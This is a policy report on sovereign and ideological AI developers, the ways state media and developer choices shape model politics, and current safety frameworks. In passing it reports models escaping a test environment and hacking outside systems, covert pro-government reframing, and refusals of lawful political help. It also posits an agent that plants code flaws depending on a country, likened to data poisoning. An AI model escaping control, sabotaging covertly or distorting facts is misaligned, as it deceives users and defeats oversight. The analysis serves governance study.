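# National, Regional and Ideological AI Developers and the Design of International AI Governance

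## National, regional and ideological AI developers

An AI developer is an organisation that trains a large AI model or alters one that somebody else trained. Chinese companies now publish some of the strongest models that anyone can download, governments from Chile to Kazakhstan pay for models of their own, and some founders build models because they dislike the values in everyone else's. An international agreement on AI safety has to deal with all of these developers, as well as the few American companies that people worried about AI governance mostly had in mind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

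### Kinds of developer, and some terms

A national developer is a company or institute whose models serve a state's aims, through public money, a mandate or close alignment with national policy. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists SK Telecom as an example. The company leads the consortium behind A.X K1, a Korean-language model that South Korea's science ministry helps to fund. A regional developer builds for a group of countries or a language area. Singapore's SEA-LION project does this for 11 South-East Asian languages, although a single government provided its budget of roughly $52 million (Chavez, *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, 2024). An ideological developer is a company, community or movement that says its models should express, or should resist, a particular political,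 religious or social doctrine. Elon Musk's company xAI is the best-known case.

Sovereign AI is a government's effort to bring AI infrastructure, models or data under domestic control, as Taiwan did with its language model TAIDE. The term is used loosely, and Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) separates a "harder" meaning, in which every component is domestic, from a "softer" one, in which a government keeps some control over dependencies it cannot end. Nearly all real projects fit the softer meaning.

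A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was in June 2026. Anthropic sells access to that model but keeps its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output) on servers it controls. A developer can instead release an "open-weight" model, publishing the weights for download so that others can run and alter the model without asking. Meta did this with Llama, which has since become the most popular base model, meaning a model that others build on. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a base model to a language, a task or a set of values. For example, the developers of TAIDE made it by training Llama on Taiwanese government and media data, in a project that cost $7.4 million.

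A middle power is a country other than the United States or China that has real AI capacity or bargaining power. France, where the AI developer Mistral is based, is an example.

Catastrophic risk means the risk of very large harm across borders, such as from mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, or AI systems that escape human control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet without authorisation and hacked into outside systems, a small and non-catastrophic example of AI escaping human control. A safety regime is a shared set of rules, tests, reports and checks that a group of states or developers accepts to reduce such risks. The European Union's AI Act is the beginning of such a regime for EU member states.

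### Why governments want their own models

Fear of being cut off is the motive with the best recent evidence. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The order came from the Commerce Department under its export-control powers, according to Fortune (2026). The government's letter gave no details. Anthropic, an interested party, wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials seemed to have learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the flaws it exposed were minor and could also be found by other public models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Engadget's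 *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), having already allowed around 100 American organisations to use Mythos again.

Foreign governments had reason to resent this. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that it would extend Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argued that American officials had not seriously considered the effect on allies. If he is right, the allies are worse off than if they had been threatened, because a government can at least bargain over a threat. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, linked the shut-off to Europe's growing desire for sovereignty.

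This fear predates June. By 2024, the team behind Japan's Fugaku model had named independence from foreign technology as a goal, and Australia's national science agency had warned that foreign models might become too expensive or unavailable. Switching to Chinese suppliers may not help. The Taiwanese news article *AI自主抗衡大國／多國布局主權AI 防美中牽制* (UDN, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Chinese officials are considering limits on foreign use of China's frontier models.

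Security is a related motive. The CLOUD Act of 2018 allows US authorities to compel US-headquartered companies to hand over data they store abroad. Chatham House, the London think tank, finds that concern about this is growing even among US allies. China requires companies that store data on its territory to give the state access, which raises the same concern about Chinese suppliers.

Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, told *The Economist* that within five to ten years the European Union could be spending about €1 trillion a year on AI use, most of it with American cloud companies if nothing changes. He called the estimate conservative, according to UDN's report on the interview. Mistral sells a European alternative to those companies, so readers should probably not accept that description.

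A government may want AI suited to its language and culture in order to avoid factual errors, even if it holds no theory of cultural sovereignty. In 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a test version of a model for traditional Chinese text. When asked for the date of National Day, the model answered 1 October, which is China's. Chavez thinks that training data from China probably made such errors more likely.

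Some governments also hope that a national model will give them influence over international rules. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) list this motive alongside security, economics and culture, but they describe it as something governments may believe and give no case in which a national model changed a negotiation. They also note that appeals to "sovereignty" can provide cover for censorship, surveillance or protectionism.

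### The United States and China as national actors

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the United States and China as cases of sovereign AI, alongside France, India and Singapore. Most other writing on sovereign AI starts from the countries that lack it, which makes American and Chinese models look like the norm.

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposes to export the whole American AI "stack", from chips to applications. CSET quotes its reasoning: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". In April 2026 the Commerce Department began taking applications from companies that want federal support for such exports, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). The government markets these packages as a way for buyers to become sovereign, but Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*,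 observes that many of the intended buyers are trying to depend less on the United States.

China's government controls what AI models say more directly than the US government does, and Chinese law requires chatbots to adhere to "core socialist" values. Chinese companies also export AI. Zhipu AI, for example, offers foreign governments what it calls "sovereign LLM infrastructure", which runs on hardware inside the customer's country. According to Chatham House, only the United States and China are trying to dominate the frontier.

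Anthropic and SK Telecom are both national developers, but to different degrees. SK Telecom built A.X K1 as part of a government programme. Anthropic is a private company that publicly disagreed with its government's order but obeyed it the same evening.

### Why ideological developers build theirs

Musk founded xAI in 2023 after complaining that OpenAI was training its chatbot to be politically correct, and he promised a "truth-seeking" alternative. Longbeard, a far smaller company, makes Magisterium AI, which uses Catholic Church documents to answer questions. Both companies are responding to a suspicion that AI models follow a doctrine even when none is declared, and researchers have measured political slant in mainstream models.

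The ideological motive is close to the national one. SEA-LION's developers, working with Singaporean public money, objected to a "West Coast American bias" in American models and to their "woke" nature, and Musk's complaint is much the same. The two groups differ in who funds and controls them, which matters more for governance than the complaint does, because an ideological developer may have no ministry that could sign an agreement on its behalf.

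### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (August 2026) has the fullest count of government-backed AI projects. It lists 184 projects in 67 countries and the European Union, up from one project in January 2023. Governments started 41 of them in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024 but fewer than the 51 started in the previous six months.

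A project has to pass three tests, which the methodology note, CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), sets out:

- A government has contributed something material, such as money, land or computing time, and a document proves it. A press release about a "strategic partnership" is not enough.
- The project has an explicit national aim, in security, the economy, or language and culture.
- The project involves real AI infrastructure, models or data. Where the budget is public, the government's share must reach $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. Where it is not, the researchers judge by the hardware or the size of the model.

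CNAS counts only projects that governments announced or activated from December 2022 onwards, and leaves out the United States and China. It also excludes projects without government backing, so private ideological developers do not appear.

Infrastructure makes up 59 percent of the projects, models 32 percent and data 9 percent. Infrastructure's share is growing, and it accounted for 80 percent of new projects in the first half of 2026.

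CNAS's August analysis reports that about 40 percent of model projects train from scratch, with no foreign base model, a new high. The index itself lists 21 such projects among approximately 63, which is a third. The 40 percent figure is probably higher because it counts only projects that disclosed their method. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) breaks down the data to January 2026, when 17 of 50 model projects were wholly from scratch. That is 34 percent of all projects, but 42.5 percent of the 40 that disclosed their method. By either measure, only a minority of projects train from scratch, and their number has roughly doubled every year.

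The others mostly rely on foreign models, and three-fifths of the foreign bases are American. Llama appears in 14 of the 25 projects that disclose a base, ahead of France's Mistral, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Only one project used Qwen before 2025, but about one more per quarter adopted it after that. Chinese models are now the base for national projects in six countries, counting a Kazakh model that the Chinese company 01.AI helped to build. Alliances do not predict the choice of base model very well. For example, the United Arab Emirates released K2-Think, which is built on Qwen, only months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a giant data-centre project with OpenAI.

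This dependence differs from the one exposed in June. Nobody can switch off a copy of Llama that a ministry has already downloaded, but Meta decides whether to release another version. In spring 2026 Meta's AI chief confirmed that a newer model, Muse Spark, was unsuitable for open release in its current form, and the governments that had built on Llama had no say in that decision. They also depend on suppliers for hardware, since Nvidia provides the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

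The total of 184 projects is easy to misread. The index counts a University of Cape Town computing centre with a grant of about $4.2 million as one project, and an Abu Dhabi cloud with a budget of $3.54 billion also as one. Ten countries account for roughly 90 percent of all disclosed spending, and the Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Some projects have only been announced, and CNAS warns that these may never materialise. Regional programmes can also be counted more than once, as a whole and again through their national facilities.

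The main limitation of the CNAS index is that it counts projects, and a count is weak evidence of capability. The index is better evidence of how many governments are anxious than of how many could build something dangerous. By CNAS's own assessment, all of the from-scratch models lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Size is a crude measure, though, and a small model can be good enough for a narrow job. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, Switzerland's from-scratch model, to translate confidential documents, and it does so better than one of Meta's Llama models.

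### Two questions that sort developers

For governance, it is useful to classify developers by how close they are to the frontier, which indicates how much harm their models could do, and by which state, if any, can give them orders, which indicates who could stop them. The placements below are rough.

| Developer | Distance from the frontier | Who can give it orders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | At it | The United States, as in June 2026 |
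| xAI | Near it | The United States |
| Moonshot AI, Alibaba | Behind the best American models, ahead of almost everyone else | China |
| SK Telecom | Well behind | South Korea, which helps to fund the model |
| SEA-LION | Far behind | Singapore |
| A movement that fine-tunes downloaded weights | Roughly as far as the base model it chose | The state where its members live, if officials can find them |

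A developer's doctrine does not settle either answer. xAI and a small religious project are both ideological developers, but they have little else in common. A developer's distance from the frontier can also change. Winter-Levy and colleagues use the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. When the premium is small, developers in the bottom row of the table are closer in capability to those in the top row, and more developers matter for catastrophic risk.

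### Why rules for a few firms in one country do not carry over

The June order worked within hours because Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls, under a government it has to obey. Such an order would be harder to enforce against most other developers. The Commerce Department does not have the same authority over Moonshot AI, and neither the department nor Meta can recall the copies of Llama that Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and Greece's Krikri are built on. Of the 50 government-backed model projects that Chavez examined, 43 publish their weights or have announced that they will, so an order will be just as hard to enforce against their users.

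Cost is another obstacle. According to Anthropic, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch. A project near the index's $250,000 minimum could not pay for that. Perhaps it should not have to if its model is weak, but an exemption for small budgets would also cover a small team that fine-tunes a very strong open-weight model and so starts with most of the base model's capabilities.

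It also matters which country writes the rules. The United States promotes its exports partly to shape global standards and governance, and in June it sorted the users of a commercial product by nationality, citing security. Officials in Paris or Jakarta who receive an American safety rule can reasonably wonder whether it is a precaution or trade policy, and they would wonder the same about a Chinese one. Even Anthropic complained that its own government had not followed a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A developer in Singapore or Seoul has at least as much reason to ask for such a process, but has no vote in the country that would have to provide it.

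## How national and political values enter a model

A developer can put values into a model at several stages, and some values enter unintentionally. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, the developer shows it examples of good answers and rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. The model learns which requests to refuse mostly at this stage. The company that offers the model to the public then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every user's question, and may run separate filters that block certain questions or answers. A law or government contract can dictate what the company does at any of these stages.

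The stage at which values enter a model determines who can remove them. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. A filter runs on the company's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights of an open model gets it without the filter. Values trained into the weights are in every copy, including one that a foreign government uses as the base for its national model.

### Training data

The slant that Musk and SEA-LION's developers complained of may come partly from training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training text of three open models and used other language models to sort the documents by political leaning. Only about 5 percent of the pre-training documents had a leaning, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one. The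 largest imbalance was in a set of example answers for post-training. Across eight policy issues, the stance of the training text and the stance of the models correlated at 0.88, and most of the models leaned that way before any post-training. Eight issues and three small, mostly English models provide limited evidence, but the result suggests that a developer who does nothing about politics will end up with a somewhat left-leaning model.

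A state can influence the same stage without access to the developer. The best evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which reports six studies, five about China and one comparing 37 countries.

The researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles that they could trace to scripts from the Chinese government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web crawls, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the Chinese part and about 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24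 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of them.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in their models' output. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media and counted how often it produced a near-copy of the rest. The models did so for 3 to almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the Chinese web, so the state-coordinated media phrases were probably in their training data.

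The causal claim rests on the third study, the only one that changed the training data and measured the effect. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on very little Chinese text, and further trained copies of it on one of three kinds of text: state-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers to Chinese-language questions about China that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text shifted answers in the same direction, but less strongly. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in Japanese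 and traditional Chinese, which share characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles.

This experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model, but it cannot measure how far such text has shifted ChatGPT. It used Llama 2, which is small and old by current standards. The scripted articles also came last in training, when text probably influences a model more. The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1, which reduces the concern that the result is peculiar to one model, but not the concern that companies train their models differently.

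The fourth study therefore asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated into a single language so that they could not tell which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, about what guessing would produce. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figures were 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet's answers and 88.2 percent for those of the larger Claude Opus, so greater scale did not reduce the effect. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

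These comparisons are observational. Chinese text written without official involvement may also be more favorable to China than English text is, and that alone could produce a gap between the languages. Waight and colleagues concede that each study on its own has more innocent explanations, and they base their argument on all six together.

The sixth study, the 37-country audit, is also correlational. It covers countries that are home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language, so that the country's own media probably supply much of the text in that language. The researchers put 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions to four GPT and Claude models, in English and in the national language. Where the press is less free, by the World Press Freedom Index, answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than answers in English.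 In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference or a slight one in the opposite direction. The pattern did not carry over when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, which suggests that these languages do not simply produce more flattering answers about every country. But countries without a free press differ from those with one in many other ways, and an audit of this kind cannot rule out all of those differences as explanations.

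The original tests ran between 2023 and early 2025. Messing, a co-author, later led a repeat on current models, and the main findings held despite two years of better models and more safety work. Across 38 countries, press freedom and pro-government answers correlated at −0.89. Every current model still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English, and the newer models reproduced state-media phrases much more often than the older ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages.

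Waight and colleagues expect such influence to be strongest where an institution publishes a lot of text, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language that few people use elsewhere. Kazakhstan would fit this description better than China. If they are right, a government whose national language is little used elsewhere could influence how every developer's models respond in that language, even if it never builds a model itself.

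### What the developer chooses

Models from different developers give different answers in the same language, so training text cannot fully explain their values. In an early study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages the model supported. The first prompt asked only for a description, as an ordinary user might. The researchers then showed the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how positive its writer seemed to be about the person. They averaged the scores over 61 labels, such as support for the European Union or for nationalisation.

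Both language and region made a difference. Answers from Western models were relatively positive about figures who stood for human rights, equality and minorities, while answers from Arab countries' models were relatively negative about them. The gap was widest between models that differed in both region and language. American models' answers in English were much more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models' answers in Chinese, which were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

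Models from the same country also differed. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures, and xAI's Grok to figures who stood for national sovereignty and central authority. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's model to central planning and to China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market and Alibaba for an international one.

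In this study, the OpenAI and Anthropic models were ideologically similar to Grok, even though xAI presents itself as an alternative to OpenAI. Meta's models were closer to Google's. A founder's stated views may therefore be a poor guide to what his model writes. The study's title somewhat overstates its findings. The researchers tested Grok 1.5, and later versions may well differ. Each model also graded its own text, and the researchers did not try to identify causes.

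### Refusals and rewritten answers in Chinese models

Post-training can also teach a model to refuse requests. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, nonviolent political activities, changing only the city names and the word for the government between versions of each request. The four main Chinese models, among them DeepSeek and Kimi, refused 86.1 percent of the requests when they were set in China, 24.0 percent when they were set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent when they were set in invented places. For example, Kimi offered a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it referred the user to official channels.

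The Chinese models' refusals follow a pattern familiar from Chinese social media, where censors have tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could lead people to act together. The models refused 59.7 percent of requests to organise others, compared with 32.6 percent of requests only to express an opinion. They even refused about half of the requests to mobilise people in support of the government. They were also less selective than the censors, refusing 42 percent of critical requests that involved no organising.

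The requests differed only in the place where they were set, so the place caused the gap in refusals. The experiment does not show that Chinese law caused this gap, because Chinese models also have different training data and different engineers. Without instruction from any Chinese regulator, American models showed a smaller version of the same gap, refusing 22.9 percent of requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy.

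Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but they may not notice when it quietly adopts a government's version of events. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for answers that did this for the Chinese government in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, a study of models that describe pictures. One answer called a column of tanks in Beijing a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre. Across nine models and 21,708 trials, 16 percent of answers to prompts in Chinese adopted the government's version in this way, compared with 6 percent of answers to prompts in English.

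The share of answers that Alibaba's Qwen reframed rose over four generations from 4.8 to 7.2, 21.4 and finally 33.0 percent, while refusals fell from 9.0 to 4.6 percent. An auditor who counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that Qwen had become more open. The newer versions were also slightly larger and the last had a different design, which may have contributed to the trend. The difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models is less certain. Chinese models reframed 3.2 times as often according to one AI judge but 1.6 times as often according to another, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Human experts often disagreed about what counts as reframing, but the AI judges missed more than half of the cases the experts did find, so the true rates are probably higher.

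### Instructions and filters

The system prompt is the easiest place to change a model's politics, and Grok provides the best-known examples. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Waight and colleagues, xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards the topic, and called the change unauthorised. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI apologised and blamed an update to Grok's instructions, which was separate from the underlying model. Among other things, the update told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

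Both episodes show that a few lines of text can greatly change a widely used chatbot's answers overnight, without retraining and without outsiders knowing until the answers appear. Testing the model a week earlier would not have predicted these answers. xAI reversed both changes, and neither episode shows that Musk, who had promised a truth-seeking chatbot, wanted these particular answers.

Filters are harder to study because, from the outside, a blocked answer looks much like a refusal by the model. Liu and colleagues counted errors from the content review on Qwen's platform as refusals, and could not separate the effects of the filters from those of the weights. However, the gap between Chinese and foreign settings also appeared, though weaker, in the small open-weight models they tested. Earlier work that Yang and colleagues cite found censorship in DeepSeek-R1's weights as well as in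 the company's online service. A government that builds its national model on Qwen or DeepSeek may therefore import some Chinese political restrictions, which it would have to find and remove through further training.

### Chinese content rules and the American procurement order

China's Interim Measures of 2023 require companies that provide generative AI services to the public to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Liu and colleagues still described the measures as the governing framework in September 2026. Yang and colleagues cite other researchers who attribute the high refusal rates of Chinese models to the measures and the enforcement campaigns that followed.

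In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. Lawfare summarises them as truth-seeking, which is also Musk's phrase, and ideological neutrality. Under the order, a model should put accuracy and objectivity first and should not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas".

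The White House budget office turned this into instructions for agencies in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to add the principles to their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report model answers that violate them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise. It bans no particular model, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains, and it exempts national security systems and models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences. Its requirements are mostly about disclosure. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, a seller that did not build the model may have to disclose the system prompts, fine-tuning and filters it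 has added, which this section has described as ways that values enter a model.

The order remained in force in late October 2026, but agencies were applying it unevenly. In May, the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) passed the principles on to its contracting officers. In August, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations urged the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, to drop the principles because they were ill-defined. The GSA largely did so. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the agency's new clause, effective from 19 October, hardly mentions "unbiased AI principles" and requires only "reasonable efforts" from contractors to make a model factual and objective. However, the clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend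 their use at any time.

The Pentagon, by contrast, has issued guidance in support of both principles, as Harper (2026) reported on 23 October in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, contractors will have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer, and the department can treat a failure to correct the problem as a breach of contract.

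Critics of the American order can fairly point out that somebody has to decide what counts as neutral, and the order's title makes clear which ideology its drafters had in mind. Buyl and colleagues argue that neutrality is itself an ideological notion, so rules like this are open to political abuse. They want governments to require developers to disclose the choices that shape a model's views instead. But the order is much less restrictive than China's rules. An American company that ignores it loses federal business but can sell the same chatbot to everyone else, while a company has to follow China's rules to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public at all.

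### Whether different values rule out shared safety rules

Developers with such different values may still be able to follow the same safety rules.

A model's answers are poor evidence of what its developer would agree to, because some of the values measured in them are unintended results of training on web text. For example, Claude and GPT-4o give answers that flatter the Chinese government when users write in Chinese, which Anthropic and OpenAI probably did not intend.

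Developers whose models disagree politically are also already subject to common rules. Google's and xAI's models were at opposite ends of the range among American models in 2024, and Alibaba's and Baidu's models differed too, yet each company has to obey the same law as its domestic rival. If political disagreement between models made common rules impossible, neither country could regulate its own industry. The real difficulty with international rules is that nobody can force the United States and China to comply, as a government can force companies. That is a problem of enforcement and trust, and it would remain even if every model gave the same answer about Taiwan.

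To share a rule, governments need to agree only on what it covers. Two governments can both forbid models to help make a pathogen while disagreeing about elections, religion and the events of 1989. Liu and colleagues found that the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. This is what one would expect if the disagreement were mainly about politics. But with only eight models, the result could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models.

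The inference is stronger for rules that require judging content. An agreement to suppress "harmful misinformation" would mean different things in Beijing and Washington, and at least one Chinese benchmark includes political content in its safety category. Negotiators would do better to leave such categories out of agreements.

Most of the differences in this section have little to do with catastrophic risk. It is bad if a student in Shanghai cannot get help with a petition, or if a chatbot describes a detention camp as a school, but neither makes a pandemic more likely. The differences that matter for catastrophic risk are in how readily a model helps with a mass-casualty weapon or an attack on a power grid, whether it stays within its operators' limits, and whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Studies of political slant do not measure these things. A few political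 requests are more relevant to catastrophic risk, such as those for help with military coups and ethnic persecution in the test set that Liu and colleagues used. A model that assisted with either could contribute to enormous harm, although often within one country.

### When loyalty to a state is the danger

A serious exception is that a model could favour a state in what it does as well as in what it writes. Suppose a power company uses an AI agent to maintain its software, and the agent leaves a flaw in the code whenever it detects that the company is in a rival country. The model's political bias would then be the security risk, so no agreement to set values aside would deal with it.

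The studies above examined political answers, not sabotage, so they do not show that any model does this, but they make the worry harder to dismiss. The Chinese models' willingness to help depended heavily on which country was named, so a model can behave differently towards different places. Waight and colleagues compare the influence of state media to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text for a model to learn from, although state influence need not be deliberate. Such behaviour can also be hard to detect. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a keyword search caught 73 percent of explicit refusals but under 5 percent of reframed answers. Deliberate sabotage would presumably be better hidden than Qwen's behaviour.

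American procurement rules already reflect this concern. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) reports that contractors must disclose, among other things, any changes a foreign government has made to a model, even if they have to get the information from another company. FedScoop notes that the clause is also stricter with models released with only their weights than with those released with their code and training data too. This is sensible, because a buyer cannot tell from the weights alone what went into them. It would also put most national models at a disadvantage, since they are at best open-weight.

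Other governments could ask the same questions about American models. After the June order to Anthropic, a foreign ministry may wonder what else an American company would do if its government asked. All governments have some interest in a rule against hidden loyalties, but they would probably not accept a rule against all loyalty, because an army that buys a model wants it to be loyal. A more plausible rule would require developers to disclose whose instructions a model puts first and any conditions under which it is meant to treat users differently depending on which country they are in.

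## The safety rules and practices these developers follow now

Few developers disclose even the general rules they want their models to follow. Of the nine leading companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a detailed specification of how their models should behave, and only Anthropic also publishes its system prompts. A shared safety regime would have to start from developers' existing practices, which are minimal at some companies.

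### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. It gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, sorted it into 37 indicators, and asked seven outside experts to grade each company. Out of a possible 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed.

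A company's home country doesn't reliably indicate its practices. The four best companies are American, but xAI, also American, did worse than two of the three Chinese companies. Mistral came last even though the European Union has gone further than most governments in regulating AI safety.

The facts that the institute collected are more useful for governance than its grades, which partly measure openness. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the four that did not were Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which also have the four lowest scores. A company that tests carefully and publishes nothing would look much like one that does not test. One indicator, whether a company's staff and leaders endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, is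 also debatable, because a careful company could reasonably decline to endorse it. Of the nine chief executives, only Z.ai's signed the statement.

| Developer | Published risk framework | Dangerous-capability tests | Outside testing | Reporting incidents to governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Detailed | Some | Has a procedure tied to legal deadlines |
| OpenAI | Yes | Detailed, broadest coverage | Several testers, including two governments' institutes | No written policy |
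| Google DeepMind | Yes | Detailed | Some | "Aims" to share information about severe risks |
| Meta | Yes | Fairly detailed | Some | Will share risk summaries "as appropriate" |
| xAI | Yes | Limited | Little disclosed | No policy found |
| Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | None disclosed | Little disclosed | Must report unlawful content under Chinese law |
| Mistral | No | None disclosed | Little disclosed | No policy found |

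### Frameworks and the retreat from pausing

In a risk framework, a developer names the capabilities it considers dangerous, sets a threshold for each, and commits to specific safeguards if a model crosses that threshold. OpenAI, for example, treated GPT-5.5 as having "High" but not "Critical" capability in both biology and hacking. It ruled out "Critical" for hacking because the model could not independently produce complete working attacks on well-defended real systems.

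The institute's reviewers complained that companies rarely express their thresholds as numbers, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also found it unclear who can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's own safety advisory group, and xAI's framework does not give any specific person or group the authority to decide.

The frameworks have also weakened in one important respect. Anthropic used to promise to pause development on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, it promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped similar commitments. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries,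 including China, stopped at the same time and under terms that everyone could verify.

If companies will stop only when their rivals do, there is good reason for an international agreement that binds the rivals too. But there is also little voluntary restraint to rely on if the agreement fails or takes years.

### Testing before release

The best-documented tests measure how much a model can help with biological and chemical weapons. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic asked nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to probe the model, and ran some tests on versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses to give an answer may still be able to give it. The experts found the model good at combining published knowledge but weak where a task needed a new approach, and overconfident about what would work. Anthropic could not be sure whether the model had crossed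 its lower threshold, for help with known weapons, so it kept the stronger safeguards. It judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, for help with novel weapons.

Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them, so the safeguards matter as much as the model's capability. If the weights were available for download, users could remove at least some of these safeguards, and the "high risk" rating would be more relevant.

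xAI's testing is thinner. Its model card for Grok 4.1 gives results on biology, chemistry and hacking questions and compares them with those of other models, but assigns no risk level and has nothing on whether the model could automate AI research. Reviewers also found no procedure connecting a bad result to a decision about release.

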